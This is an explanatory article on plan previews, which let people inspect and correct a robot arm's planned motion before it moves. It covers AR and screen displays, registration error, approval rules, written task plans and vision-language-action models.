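# Previewing a robot's plan so that a person can correct it before the robot moves

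## What a plan preview is and the argument for using one

A plan preview shows a person what a robot is going to do before it moves, while they can still change the plan. For example, a robot arm might have to carry a full mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. Without a preview, the person who asked for the coffee only learns how the arm will get around the laptop by watching it move. With a preview, they might put on a headset and watch a transparent copy of the arm make the trip first, or read a short list of steps on a screen. They start the real arm only when they are satisfied with the plan.

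The mug is a useful example because its errors are easy to picture and include more than collisions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) gave a simulated arm a similar task while studying how robots can learn people's preferences. They listed four features that matter: the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. They score a trip ξ as R(ξ) = Σₜ w · φ(sₜ), where φ(sₜ) holds the measured features at moment t and w holds the weights a person puts on them. Nobody has given the robot these weights, and few people could write down their own. A preview could help, in principle, because someone who could not say how many centimetres from the laptop is far enough can still see that a particular trip comes too close.

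### From request to motion

The cycle has five stages: software proposes a plan, a display shows it, a person judges it, they approve, reject or edit it, and the robot executes what they approved. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) implements all five stages with a pair of real robot arms at a table. A camera locates the objects, and the system copies them into a simulation. The user types a request, a language model turns it into a sequence of steps, and the simulated arms carry them out. If the result looks wrong, the user can reword the request, add or reorder steps, or change a detail such as the gripper's position, and run the simulation again. The physical arms move only when the user is satisfied.

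For the mug, suppose the planner (the software that computes the movement) returns the shortest route, which passes ten centimetres above the keyboard. The person watches the virtual arm follow this route. They can then approve the plan and take the risk, reject it and leave the mug where it is, or edit it by dragging a waypoint (one of the points that define the route) behind the screen.

An edited plan needs to be checked again because the edit can cause new collisions. To reach the new point behind the screen, the arm may have to bend differently, and a route that clears the laptop may now swing the elbow into a lamp or tip the mug. *Immersive Robot Programming Interface for Human-Guided Automation and Randomized Path Planning* (2024) describes a loop in which the system simulates the motion and shows it to the operator, who moves the waypoints if there is a problem. This repeats until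 the operator confirms that every link of the arm follows a safe path.

In the virtual-reality system of *What you see is (not) what you get* (2023), users also check that the virtual scene matches the real one before they watch the first preview. If a laptop is missing from the virtual desk, the preview shows a mug moving over bare wood, and even careful watching won't reveal any danger to the laptop.

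A person still has to look at the plan because one that avoids collisions may not do what the person wants, a point that *What you see is (not) what you get* makes about its own planner. The system of Schroder and colleagues, for example, checks each generated plan automatically and raises the path where an arm or the object it holds would hit something on the way. That is sensible for most objects, but with the mug it could lift the coffee clear of the laptop's edge and carry it straight over the keyboard.

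### Trajectory, grasp and task plan

A person can look at the same plan at three levels, and each exposes errors that the others hide.

The task plan is the most abstract kind, an ordered list of steps such as "pick up the mug, then place it on the coaster". A person reading it can catch the wrong mug, the wrong destination or a missing step. The task plan also shows which methods the robot has chosen. In an example from *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality* (2023), a robot making iced tea could heat the water in a kettle or a microwave, then cool it in a fridge or with ice cubes. The user's augmented-reality glasses show a virtual double of the robot acting out the chosen sequence, and the user approves or corrects it before the real robot starts.

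The next level down is the grasp, which is where and at what angle the gripper closes on the object. The step "pick up the mug" doesn't specify the grasp, but a gripper that comes down over the rim puts its fingers in the coffee, and one that holds the mug low on its body may leave no room to set it down.

The trajectory is the timed sequence of positions through which the robot's joints will pass. In *ROS2MR*, Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026) convert planned motions into files that a headset can play. They note that each entry in a trajectory has a set of joint positions, the time at which the arm should reach them and, optionally, the joints' velocities. If the headset simply played one entry per frame, the length of the animation would depend on how many entries the planner stored. The preview would then show the right route at the wrong speed, which is a serious problem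 when the robot is carrying a full mug. Trajectory errors in the example include passing over the keyboard, tilting the cup, starting or stopping so sharply that the coffee spills, and catching something with the elbow. All four of the features that Merker and colleagues list are also part of the trajectory. How much of this a person can see depends on the display. A line that traces only the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, shows neither the elbow nor the tilt.

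The levels are nested. In Schroder and colleagues' system, a single "pick and place" step contains nine smaller ones: two moves, closing the gripper, four more moves, opening the gripper and a final move. The user can choose whether to open the step and inspect its parts, but has to guess which level contains the problem. The task plan "Pick up the mug, then place it on the coaster" may be correct even though the arm's motion spills coffee on the laptop, and a smooth trajectory may deliver the wrong mug.

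### Displays that look like previews

Many robots signal their next movement to people who have no say in it. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, a review of this kind of signalling, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) sort the people around a robot into four groups: collaborators, who share its task; observers, who supervise it and must be ready to step in; coworkers, who have their own task alongside it; and bystanders, who only share the space. Coworkers and bystanders need to know where the robot is going so that they can keep clear. Gu, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) built a display for this purpose in *Seeing Thru Walls*. A person fetches objects from around a corner while a mobile robot roams the corridor, and a headset shows the robot through the wall with an arrow pointing to its goal. The arrow helps the person decide where to walk but gives them no way to send the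 robot elsewhere. Likewise, a line marking the mug's route can warn a colleague who reaches across the desk for a stapler, but it is a preview only for someone who can redraw it.

A preview differs from an explanation after a failure in its timing. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervision of automatic machines into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A preview fits between programming and monitoring, when the instructions exist but the motion has not begun. An explanation of why the robot spilled coffee on a laptop serves diagnosis and learning. It could use the same animation as a preview and might well improve the next trip, but it comes too late to prevent the damage.

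When a person steers a robot's arm live with a joystick, the robot has no plan to preview because the person does all the planning. Pascher and colleagues leave such one-to-one remote control out of their review for this reason. Remote operation can include a preview if the robot does some of the planning. In *Semi-Autonomous Planning and Visualization in Virtual Reality* (2021), the operator sets waypoints and the planner tries to connect them. If it succeeds, a copy of the virtual robot performs the planned motion, which the operator can adjust before approving it.

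A display that shows the path only while the robot is already moving, with a stop button beside it, is hard to classify. *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (2017) describes something close to this. Holograms mark up the workspace with details of the plan being executed, and a panel has controls to start and stop it. The display partly serves as a preview, because the person can still stop the arm before it reaches the rest of the path. But the time to judge that path is short and keeps shrinking. If the mug is half a metre from the laptop and moves towards it at a quarter of a metre per second, the person has two seconds, less the time the arm needs to stop, to notice the problem, decide and press the button. Stopping also doesn't undo the movement so far, and may leave a full mug hanging over the keyboard. The display is better classified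 as a monitoring display with an emergency stop. It would be a full preview if the person saw the path before pressing start.

### Approval, veto and silence

A preview needs a rule for what happens when the person does nothing. Aviation researchers, who faced this problem decades ago with autopilots, distinguish two such rules. Under management by consent, or approval before execution, the machine does nothing until a person explicitly agrees. An Airbus A320, for instance, does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action. *Automation management strategies*, a survey that asked airline pilots which arrangement they preferred, makes the same distinction.

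The two rules are adjacent levels on a scale of automation that appears on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation if and when the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the recommendation, then proceeds automatically unless the human vetoes it. At level 7, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, so the human can no longer preview the action.

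Suppose the phone rings just as the virtual arm starts to move a mug across the desk, and the person turns away. If the system requires approval, the real arm stays still, but under a veto rule it carries the mug along the planned route once the time to object runs out. The software cannot tell whether the person watched closely and had no objection or was on the phone. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2025), in *ERUPT*, chose approval for their headset system. A virtual robot runs through the planned path, the user can check how near it comes to surrounding objects, and the physical arm moves only after the user presses a button labelled "Execute Trajectory".

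Requiring approval is therefore the safer default wherever the robot can stand still without causing harm, as with a mug on a desk. But approval doesn't guarantee that the person checked the plan, since someone who has approved forty good plans in a row may approve the next one without looking.

### Four premises

The argument for previews depends on four separate claims, even though it seems obvious that it is better to see a mistake before it happens.

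1. The robot does what the preview showed.
2. The person notices errors in what they see.
3. The person can correct the errors they notice.
4. The benefit of the corrections exceeds the cost of the reviewing.

The conclusion is that people get better results from the robot with a preview than without one. It needs all four premises, because they form a chain. Let p be the chance that the robot, left to itself, would get the job wrong, and L the loss if it did. Let f be the share of those cases in which the preview shows the fault, h the share of visible faults that the person flags, and c the share of flagged faults that they put right before the robot moves. Let K be the cost of reviewing, including the cost of turning down plans that were sound. The expected gain from the preview is then

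gain = p × f × h × c × L − K.

If f, h or c is zero, the product is zero and the gain is −K. If K is large enough, the gain is negative even when all three are fairly high. Because the three are multiplied, moderate values can still leave many faults uncorrected. With invented figures of 0.9 for f, 0.7 for h and 0.8 for c, the product is about 0.5, so about half of the faults go uncorrected even though each part works most of the time.

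The first premise concerns fidelity, the match between the preview and the robot's actual behaviour. Suppose the virtual arm swings wide of the laptop, but the real arm clips the screen because the robot's estimate of the laptop's position is slightly wrong. The person judged the preview correctly, but that did not prevent the collision. The preview may even do harm, which the formula leaves out, because a person who has approved a safe-looking route may watch the real arm less closely than they would have without a preview. Fidelity is also harder to achieve for some robots than for others. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, may have no complete plan to display before the robot starts moving. Schroder and colleagues list the opacity of such models as one reason users struggle to check what a robot will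 do.

Aviation gives good reason to treat the second and third premises separately, because a crew can notice a problem without knowing how to correct it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) treats failing to detect an error and failing to correct a detected one as distinct failures with different causes. One of its examples is the Airbus that crashed on its approach to Nagoya in 1994. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, and the autopilot trimmed the nose upwards while the crew tried to continue the landing. The pilots recognised that something was wrong, but they could not work out the cause or that they needed to disengage the autopilot, and 264 people died.

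A preview is more forgiving than a cockpit because the robot is standing still and the person can always reject the plan. Rejecting plans may be enough to prevent damage, but it doesn't get the coffee delivered. If the planner keeps proposing routes over the laptop's keyboard, the person will eventually fetch the mug themselves. To get the job done, the person has to give a correction that the robot can carry out and that doesn't introduce a new error, such as a detour that avoids the screen but tilts the cup.

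The fourth premise can fail even when the other three hold. Checking the mug's route in a headset might take a minute, when the person could move the mug by hand in five seconds. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often the arm would have gone wrong and on what is in the way. Replacing the laptop with a closed notebook would change the answer, even if the robot, the display and the person's eyesight stayed the same.

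## Showing a planned motion in augmented reality or on a screen

A planner outputs a list of numbers, and people can't tell by reading them whether the arm will carry a mug over a keyboard. Display software has to turn the numbers into a picture of the arm, and in augmented reality it also has to align that picture with the real desk.

### From joint angles to a picture in the room

In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) connected a two-armed robot to a HoloLens, Microsoft's see-through headset. The headset received each plan as a trajectory. To draw the arm, software has to calculate where the planned joint angles put each of its parts, which roboticists call forward kinematics.

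Suppose a simple arm has an upper link 40 cm long and a forearm 30 cm long. If the upper link rises 30° above the horizontal and the forearm slopes 30° below it, the elbow is 34.6 cm out from the shoulder and 20 cm up, while the gripper is 60.6 cm out and 5 cm up. Real arms usually have six or seven joints and move in three dimensions, but the calculation still starts at the base and applies each joint's rotation and each link's length in turn.

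This gives positions relative to the robot's base. The headset needs them relative to the wearer's eye, so the software multiplies each point by a chain of coordinate transforms:

p_eye = E(τ) · A · M · Fᵢ(q(t)) · pᵢ

From right to left, pᵢ is a point on link i of the arm, in that link's own coordinates. Fᵢ(q(t)) is the forward kinematics for the joint angles q planned for time t. M converts from the robot's base to a printed marker on the desk, and A converts from the marker to the map of the room that the headset builds with its cameras. E(τ) converts from that map to the wearer's eye at the current time τ. Each transform is a 4 × 4 matrix that combines a rotation with a shift. Together, M and A form the registration, which aligns the display's coordinates with the robot's.

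The formula has two time variables, t for time in the plan and τ for real time. F changes with t as the virtual arm moves through its plan. When the wearer walks around the desk, E changes over τ, and the headset redraws the arm many times a second to keep up. If the wearer pauses the preview, t stops but τ continues, so the paused arm stays in its place on the desk while they look at it from the other side.

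*AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing* (2019) describes using a marker to link a headset's position to a robot's. The developers placed the marker at a known position relative to the robot, and the headset detected it once. They could then remove the marker because the headset kept track of its own position in the room.

A tablet uses the same chain, with its camera in place of the eye. The view on an ordinary monitor doesn't depend on the viewer's position, since the viewer moves a virtual camera with a mouse, but it requires a model of the surroundings. Rosen and colleagues used a depth camera near the robot to provide this model for their monitor display. Such a camera must also be aligned with the robot.

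### How far a small alignment error moves the picture

Suppose the registration is perfect except that A is rotated by 1° about the vertical. A point 1,000 mm from the marker that should appear at (1000, 0) instead appears at (1000 cos 1°, 1000 sin 1°) = (999.8, 17.5), which is 17.5 mm to the side. In general, a rotation error of θ shifts a point at distance r from the marker by 2r sin(θ/2), or roughly rθ with θ in radians, so the same 1° error moves a point 300 mm away by about 5 mm. A position error shifts every point by the same amount. If the software places the marker 5 mm too far left, the whole virtual arm also appears 5 mm too far left.

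An error of one degree is easy to make, because on a marker 10 cm wide it means misjudging the position of one edge by less than 2 mm. Placing the marker close to the laptop reduces the effect of angular errors in A there, since that effect grows with distance from the marker. But the effect of angular errors in M grows with distance from the robot's base, so someone still has to measure the marker's orientation relative to the robot carefully.

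The simplest way to register a headset is by eye. Rosen and colleagues' users grabbed a life-size virtual robot and moved it until it lined up with the real one. In *Referencing between a Head-Mounted Device and Robotic Manipulators* (2019), twelve alignments by hand had an average error of 27.5 mm, with individual errors ranging from under 4 mm to almost 139 mm. Software then refined each alignment by fitting the robot's known shape to the surfaces the headset had scanned, which cut the average to 4.9 mm. The researchers had no independent measurement of the robot's true position, so that figure is the gap between the model and the scanned surface and doesn't include any error in the scan itself.

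Aligning a virtual robot with a real one by eye is probably hard partly because people misjudge depth. The virtual robot can look right from the front and still be too far back. *Reflective-AR Display* (2019) supports this explanation. Users who aligned a virtual arm with a real one were off by 30.2 mm on average, and by 16.5 mm when a virtual mirror gave them another view of the scene.

Printed markers are more consistent. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025) reports aligning a virtual-reality system with a robot arm 20 times using a marker board. The average error, measured with motion capture, was 5.1 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.9 mm. The test left out system delays, so these figures apply to a scene at rest.

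Tracking a marker continuously, rather than looking at it once, takes computing power that the headset needs for drawing. *Opportunities and Limitations of Mixed Reality Holograms in Industrial Robotics* (2020) reports that continuous tracking on a first-generation HoloLens reduced the display rate from 60 frames a second to 40 and made the virtual objects unstable, especially during fast movements. A head turning at 100° a second moves 1.7° between frames at the higher rate and 2.5° at the lower one. The headset's own tracking is also imperfect, and Rosen and colleagues noticed a drift of several centimetres over long use. That much drift may not matter when a mug should clear a laptop by ten centimetres, but it does when the robot has to grasp the mug by its handle.

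### One plan from start to finish

In Ngui and colleagues' demonstration of the headset toolkit ERUPT, the user lays a printed marker on a table that the headset has already scanned, and the software puts the base of a virtual robot there. A physical robot of the same type stands on the same table.

Next, the user opens a menu on the left controller, creates a block, stretches it and puts it where the arm should not go. The headset sends the block to MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning program, which then treats it as solid. The user sets the start of the motion to the physical arm's current position and drags the virtual gripper to the goal. The headset then calculates joint angles that would put the gripper there, the reverse of forward kinematics.

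The user then chooses a planning algorithm, sets a time limit and a number of attempts, and sends the request. If planning fails, the user gets an error code. If it succeeds, a cyan robot moves along the route from a green arm at the start to an orange one at the goal. The user can walk around the cyan robot to see how much room it leaves beside the block, and if the route is good enough, they press "Execute Trajectory".

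A virtual block can represent a real object, but users can also add one to change the robot's route. ERUPT does not yet let them edit a trajectory directly, so someone who dislikes a route has to change the planning problem and request a new route. In the mug example, they could place a tall block over the laptop, and the planner would have to go around it. This would keep the mug from passing over the keyboard but would not prevent it from tilting, since the block only restricts where the mug can go.

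Simple shapes are also much faster to add. A cube took 38 milliseconds on average, while a detailed shape of 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds, and the picture nearly froze in the slowest moments. The obstacles can't move, so the plan can't account for a colleague's arm reaching for the stapler. Ngui and colleagues showed that ERUPT's full cycle works and measured speed, but they have not yet run a user study, so we don't know how many bad plans people would catch with it.

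### Animation, trail, path or volume

The same trajectory can take several forms on a display, and each leaves something out.

| Form | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Looping animation | The whole arm, its order of movement and its speed | Everything except the current moment, so the viewer has to wait and remember |
| Trail of arm poses | The arm's shape at many points, all at once | Speed, whatever happens between the poses, and often the scene behind them |
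| Gripper path only | The route of the hand, with little clutter | The elbow, the other links and usually the tilt of the object |
| Swept volume | All the space the arm will occupy at some time | Order, direction, speed and the arm's pose at any moment |

Rosen and colleagues tried several ways to show a robot arm's planned motion in a headset. They began with a looping animation, which was the easiest for the headset to draw, but in early tests people had to watch it several times to inspect the whole motion. A continuous trail of arms looked cluttered and took too much processing. A line for the gripper alone was easy to draw but showed too little. They settled on a sparse trail of simplified arms, shaded from light to dark to show direction, and used it in an experiment on how well people spot collisions.

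A sparse trail has gaps. If the gripper travels 60 cm in a straight line and the display shows five evenly spaced arms, neighbouring copies of the gripper are 15 cm apart, and an open laptop screen seen edge-on fits between two of them. Adding more arms closes the gaps but blocks the view. Hauck, Abdlkarim and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *ReachVox*, where they wanted people to position a car engine so that a robot could weld it. In a pilot with six participants, a cloud of semi-transparent arms gave a good idea of the space the robot would take up but covered the parts of the engine where people needed to look for collisions.

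Hauck and colleagues replaced the arms with small coloured spheres around the engine, green where the robot could reach and red where it couldn't. Twenty people needed an average of 1.5 attempts to find a workable position with the spheres, compared with 2.5 when they had only a virtual arm to drag around. The spheres show whether the robot can reach a place without a collision, but unlike a plan preview, they don't show how it will get there.

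A swept volume is all the space that a robot arm passes through during a motion. It is useful when a person needs to know whether the arm will ever enter a particular space, as participants did in the best-known comparison of display forms, *Mind the ARm* (Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues, 2020). The study aimed to reduce the shutdowns that occur when an industrial robot's sensors detect a collision with a person. Eighteen people did a small mental task in a workspace they shared with a robot arm, while a headset showed them the arm's upcoming motion so that they could get out of its way.

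In *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, Schreiter, Tan and colleagues describe the three displays as a line for the end effector (Path), a virtual copy of the arm (Preview) and a cylinder (Volume). Hauck and colleagues instead describe Volume as a translucent disc with colours for safe and unsafe regions. Either way, Volume was much coarser than an exact swept volume. People had to turn their heads significantly further to understand the motion with Path and Preview than with Volume. Volume also felt the safest, and people using it could let the arm come closer and still leave without causing a shutdown.

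This is good evidence for using a simple volume to warn people, but weak evidence for using one to review plans. Gruenefeld and colleagues' participants had to decide when to move themselves, and a clear boundary is enough for that. Someone reviewing the mug's route has to decide whether the arm should move that way. A cylinder around the arm could cover the laptop whether the mug passes behind the screen or over the keyboard, and it would look the same if the mug were upside down.

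Schreiter and colleagues compared smaller marks along a path. Six people watched a robot move a mock ultrasound probe through four poses, which the headset marked with spheres, V-shaped arrows or copies of the probe. The participants ranked arrows highest because these showed the direction of travel, and complained that the copies, like a continuous ribbon along the path, hid part of the scene. With six participants and short, straight movements, the study gives only a first indication of what people prefer. Of the three marks, only the copies show the tool's full orientation, which matters when a robot is carrying something like a cup of coffee.

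### Straight lines and a robot that blocks the view

The most detailed complaints about such displays come from users of *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a tablet app that lets people create robot training data without a robot. They use their hands to guide a full-size virtual arm around a real table. Although the users had specified the motions themselves, they still had to judge from a picture whether the arm would hit anything, as someone reviewing a robot's plan must.

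In an early version, Wang and colleagues drew the gripper's route as a straight green line between points. Three of the ten people who tried it said the line helped them understand what the robot would do, and three others wanted a more accurate one. The team replaced the line with the gripper's actual curved path. The difference matters most near an obstacle, where a straight line may clear a laptop that the curved path would hit.

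Four of the ten participants complained that the virtual robot blocked their view. It was as large as the real arm, and on a tablet held near the object it could fill much of the screen. One option hid the virtual robot and showed only a cylinder for the gripper, green when open and red when closed. Wang and colleagues expected this to be unpopular because it hid the joints, but on average people preferred it to an arm that followed their hand in real time. The most popular option was the visible robot with a line showing its path. Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding the joints caused little trouble because the arm moved in nearly straight lines, so its motion was easy to predict. The motion would be harder to predict if the arm had to fold around an obstacle such as a laptop.

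The final version keeps the robot but makes it partly transparent during replay. It also draws the gripper's shadow on the table to show what is below it, and users can carry the tablet around to look from other angles. Transparency seems to help in virtual reality too. Hauck and colleagues cite a study by Gloumeau and Pettifer in which people operating a remote robot preferred a see-through one because it hid less.

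In a test with 14 people, EVE had a higher success rate than three other ways of recording a motion, including moving a real arm by hand. An experimenter judged collisions with the virtual arm by eye and may have missed some. Many users failed with one of the other methods, an older augmented-reality app called AR2-D2, because they assumed that the virtual arm would avoid real obstacles. Users can't tell from seeing a realistic arm on a real table whether the software has any model of the objects around it.

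### Showing a grasp

Previewing a grasp requires a closer view than previewing a route. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) displayed a planned grasp with two virtual objects. A wireframe showed where the robot had located the cube in the person's hand, and a faint copy of the gripper showed how the robot planned to grip the cube. Both followed the cube until the person gave a voice command, then stayed still while the arm moved in.

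Drawing the object separately from the gripper lets a person tell two kinds of error apart. If a wireframe mug floats beside the real one, the robot has the wrong location for the mug. If the wireframe fits but the virtual fingers are inside the rim, the robot has located the mug correctly but chosen a bad grasp. However, poor registration can also shift the wireframe, which looks exactly like an error in the robot's vision.

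Sixteen people each completed three successful handovers of the cube in every condition. When the robot located the cube accurately, four attempts failed with the display and four without it. When Newbury and colleagues added errors of about 10 cm and 10° to the robot's estimate, failures rose to ten without the display and stayed at four with it. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because the display is useful when there is an error to see. The correction was unusual because people moved the cube to where the gripper was going instead of changing the robot's plan. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) uses the same idea with a newer headset, the Meta Quest 3. Neither system helps with a mug standing on a desk unless the person is willing to go and move it.

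*Physical Human-Robot Interaction for Grasping in Augmented Reality via Rigid-Soft Robot Synergy* (Huang, Klusmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a soft, trunk-like arm on the end of a rigid one. A virtual copy of the robot acts out the whole command, including the grasp, before the user confirms it. This can show whether the object might slip, which a still image of a gripper can't. Forward kinematics alone can't predict the shape of a soft arm, which sags and springs back, so the preview runs in a physics simulator. Huang and colleagues had to film the real arm hanging, swinging and curling to estimate its stiffness, its damping and the response of its motors. The preview therefore depends on many more estimates than a still image does, though it can show much more.

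### Headset, tablet, projector or monitor

The choice of device determines where people can stand, what they can do with their hands and who else can see the plan. A headset draws the arm from the wearer's own viewpoint, with depth, and leaves both hands free, but people without a headset can't see the plan. *ARCOR2* (2023) notes that headsets are expensive, have a narrow field of view and often rely on gestures that people have to learn. With a narrow field of view, the wearer may see the arm's gripper but not its elbow.

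A tablet is cheaper, and people already know how to use one. But it occupies at least one hand and shows the scene on a flat screen from its camera's position. Four of Wang and colleagues' first ten users had trouble judging how far away the virtual arm was. Moving the tablet sideways helps, because near objects shift more on the screen than distant ones.

*Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that projectors put the plan directly on the work surface, where everyone can see it without special equipment. They show well which part of a desk the arm will cross. They can't make a virtual mug appear in mid-air, so height and tilt need some other sign, such as a number beside the projected path. Objects on the desk also block the light, and Rosen and colleagues point out that only a limited number of viewers can see three-dimensional graphics in the correct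 perspective.

Projection may be a reasonable choice for flat information. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Andersen in which projected instructions led to fewer errors than text or a monitor. Hauck and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 20 people found a projected boundary around a robot's work zone more plausible than a similar one shown in a HoloLens.

A monitor is the easiest display to share, because several people can look at it together and point at a problem. It is also the only one of these displays that works well from another building. However, viewers see the plan in a model of the room and have to match it to the real one. Many of Rosen and colleagues' participants found it cumbersome to move around the virtual robot with a mouse, and about a third said they liked being able to walk around it in the headset.

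Headsets don't reliably reduce effort. *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (Willibald, Martensen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. Some found that augmented reality made programming a robot more mentally demanding, while one with industrial programmers found that it lowered mental load but took longer. The paper's own system hides most of the robot's motion until late in the process. The user marks the surface to sand, trims the area the software proposes, and only then watches a virtual robot carry out the trajectory. This makes some sense for sanding, where the right area largely determines the right path. With the mug, the start and destination don't determine the path between them, which is the important part.

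*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared augmented-reality glasses with a phone and showed the same information on both, whereas comparisons between devices often change the information too. Thirty participants moved through an obstacle course while a four-legged robot searched it, and red arrows showed the next 4.5 metres of the robot's route. The researchers stopped the task at intervals to ask participants what was going on. Compared with the phone, the glasses improved people's basic awareness of the robot, but not their understanding of what it was doing, their predictions of what it would do next or their awareness of the surroundings.

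Eye tracking suggested a reason. People wearing AR glasses spent less time looking at a map, but they used that time to look at the virtual graphics rather than the room. Reviewing a mug's route is easier, since the person can stand still and replay the motion. They could still make the same mistake if they watched the virtual mug all the way across the desk and never looked at the lamp beside the robot's elbow.

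## Showing a plan as written steps or as marks on the camera image

A robot can also present its plan as text or as marks on its camera image, neither of which requires a headset. These formats show less of the movement than a virtual arm does, but people can read them quickly and change them with a sentence or by touch.

### From a request to a list of steps

A large language model can write a task plan because the plan is text. The model's input typically contains the person's request, the names of the objects on the desk and the actions the robot can perform. The model then generates the plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. For the mug, it might write "pick up the blue mug, carry it round the laptop, put it on the coaster". Likely text isn't always a workable plan, so other software has to check the steps and turn them into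 movements.

Roboticists often store the steps as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that can specify what happens when a step fails. A signal starts at the root and passes through control nodes, which determine what runs next. It then reaches nodes that perform an action or check a condition. Each node returns a status of success, failure or running. In the tree for the mug task, the robot could check that the coaster is free before it grasps, carries and releases the mug. If the check failed, the robot could follow another branch and put the mug on the desk instead.

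*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes software that lets people correct a behaviour tree by speaking. The software builds the first version from one video of a person doing the task. Each target position starts as a matrix of numbers, so the software translates it into three labels: the nearest named point on another object, whether the moving object is above, touching or below that point, and how far it turns, to the nearest 45°. A cup on a plate becomes "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the tree on a screen and asks for changes through a microphone, and a language model rewrites it. If the new version is worse, the user can restore the old one. The robot moves only after the user sends it the final plan.

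In one test the camera measured the height of a jug incorrectly, so the tree put the spout below the rim of the glass and the jug hit the glass. When the user asked for pouring without contact, the language model changed "below" to "above". Ten people then used the system to extend a plan that wiped only part of a tray. All ten got a plan that cleaned the whole tray, after an average of 2.4 requests. They were fully satisfied with 17 of the 24 changes, partly satisfied with four and dissatisfied with three.

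### What words convey and what they leave out

Words are good for identifying an object ("the blue mug"), giving the order of steps ("close the laptop first") and stating a purpose or circumstance. Purposes and circumstances are the hardest of these to draw. In an example from Merlo and colleagues, a user adds that "the cup is full", which may lead the language model to allow more time for carrying it. An animation could show the slower movement but not the reason for it.

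Clearance is much harder to put into words. In Merlo and colleagues' system, "above" covers every height more than 1 cm over the reference point. If the language model introduces the word, the software sets the height to 15 cm, but a position that came from the video keeps its original height. A mug crossing the keyboard with 2 cm of clearance and one crossing with 15 cm would both appear as "above". Written steps don't show force either. The first plan for the tray included a target "below" its surface, and the robot pressed down with more than 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6 kg object.

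Written steps usually leave out the details of the grasp as well. They can give speed as a number, but few people can tell from "four seconds" whether a full mug will spill. More detail would help only up to a point, because a list of every joint angle is as unreadable as the planner's raw output.

Language can also cause errors when a person corrects the plan. Merlo and colleagues tried 20 requests to pour more or less water, and the language model handled 17 correctly. One failure was "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", a request for more water, for which the model reduced the pouring angle. The user sees the revised tree before the robot moves, so they have a chance to notice the smaller angle.

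### Why some robots have no plan to show

A vision-language-action model normally outputs robot actions rather than a list of steps. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the basic design as a function π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains camera images, the instruction and the current state of the robot's joints. The output Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁] is a chunk of the next H actions, each a short row of numbers for moving the arm and gripper.

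These chunks are short, each covering a second of movement in *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026). If moving the mug takes eight seconds, the robot has generated only the first chunk when the arm starts, because the later ones depend on camera images it hasn't taken yet. A preview can't animate the full trajectory unless a simulator supplies the missing images.

Some designs split the work between a slow model that interprets the scene and a fast one that moves the arm. This doesn't necessarily help a reviewer, who may not be able to read what the slow model passes on. Kadam and Parsa distinguish designs in which it passes on latent features, which are internal numbers with no fixed translation into words, from designs in which it passes on something readable, such as a written subtask, a path on the image or a picture of the goal.

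Developers can also train a single model to write before it acts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, used a text with three parts: all the steps in the task, the steps already done and the step to do now. Recordings of robots rarely come with such text, so another AI model, Gemini, watched the videos, divided them into steps and wrote a sentence for each. The researchers checked its work, then trained the robot's model on a weighted sum of two errors:

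L = λ_text × L_text + λ_action × L_action

L_text measures how badly the model predicts the written plan, and L_action measures how badly it predicts the movement that follows. Neither directly measures whether the movement carries out the sentence the model has just written.

Generating the text also takes time, often several seconds per step, according to *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026). The same paper reports that training on written reasoning improves a robot even if it writes nothing while working. Developers who care only about task success therefore have a good reason to turn off the text.

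### MolmoAct's editable line

In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model of the same name to draw its plan instead of writing it. The model first generates a coarse depth map of the scene, then a line on the camera image that shows where the gripper will go, and finally the action. The depth map consists of 100 tokens, each standing for one of 128 learned depth patterns.

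The line, or trace, is a sequence of one to five points, τ = (p₁, …, p_L). Each point pᵢ = (uᵢ, vᵢ) is a position in the image, with both coordinates scaled from 0 to 255. The first point marks the gripper's current position, and the last marks its position at the end of the task. Up to three more points fall at even intervals in between, so the trace has at most four straight segments, however long the movement is.

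To make training examples, Lee and colleagues asked an existing vision-language model to point to the gripper in every frame of a recording, then joined the points. MolmoAct learned to predict the trace token by token, as it would predict text. With I for the image, T for the instruction, d for the depth tokens and a for the action, the whole process is

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) × p(τ | I, T, d) × p(a | I, T, d, τ).

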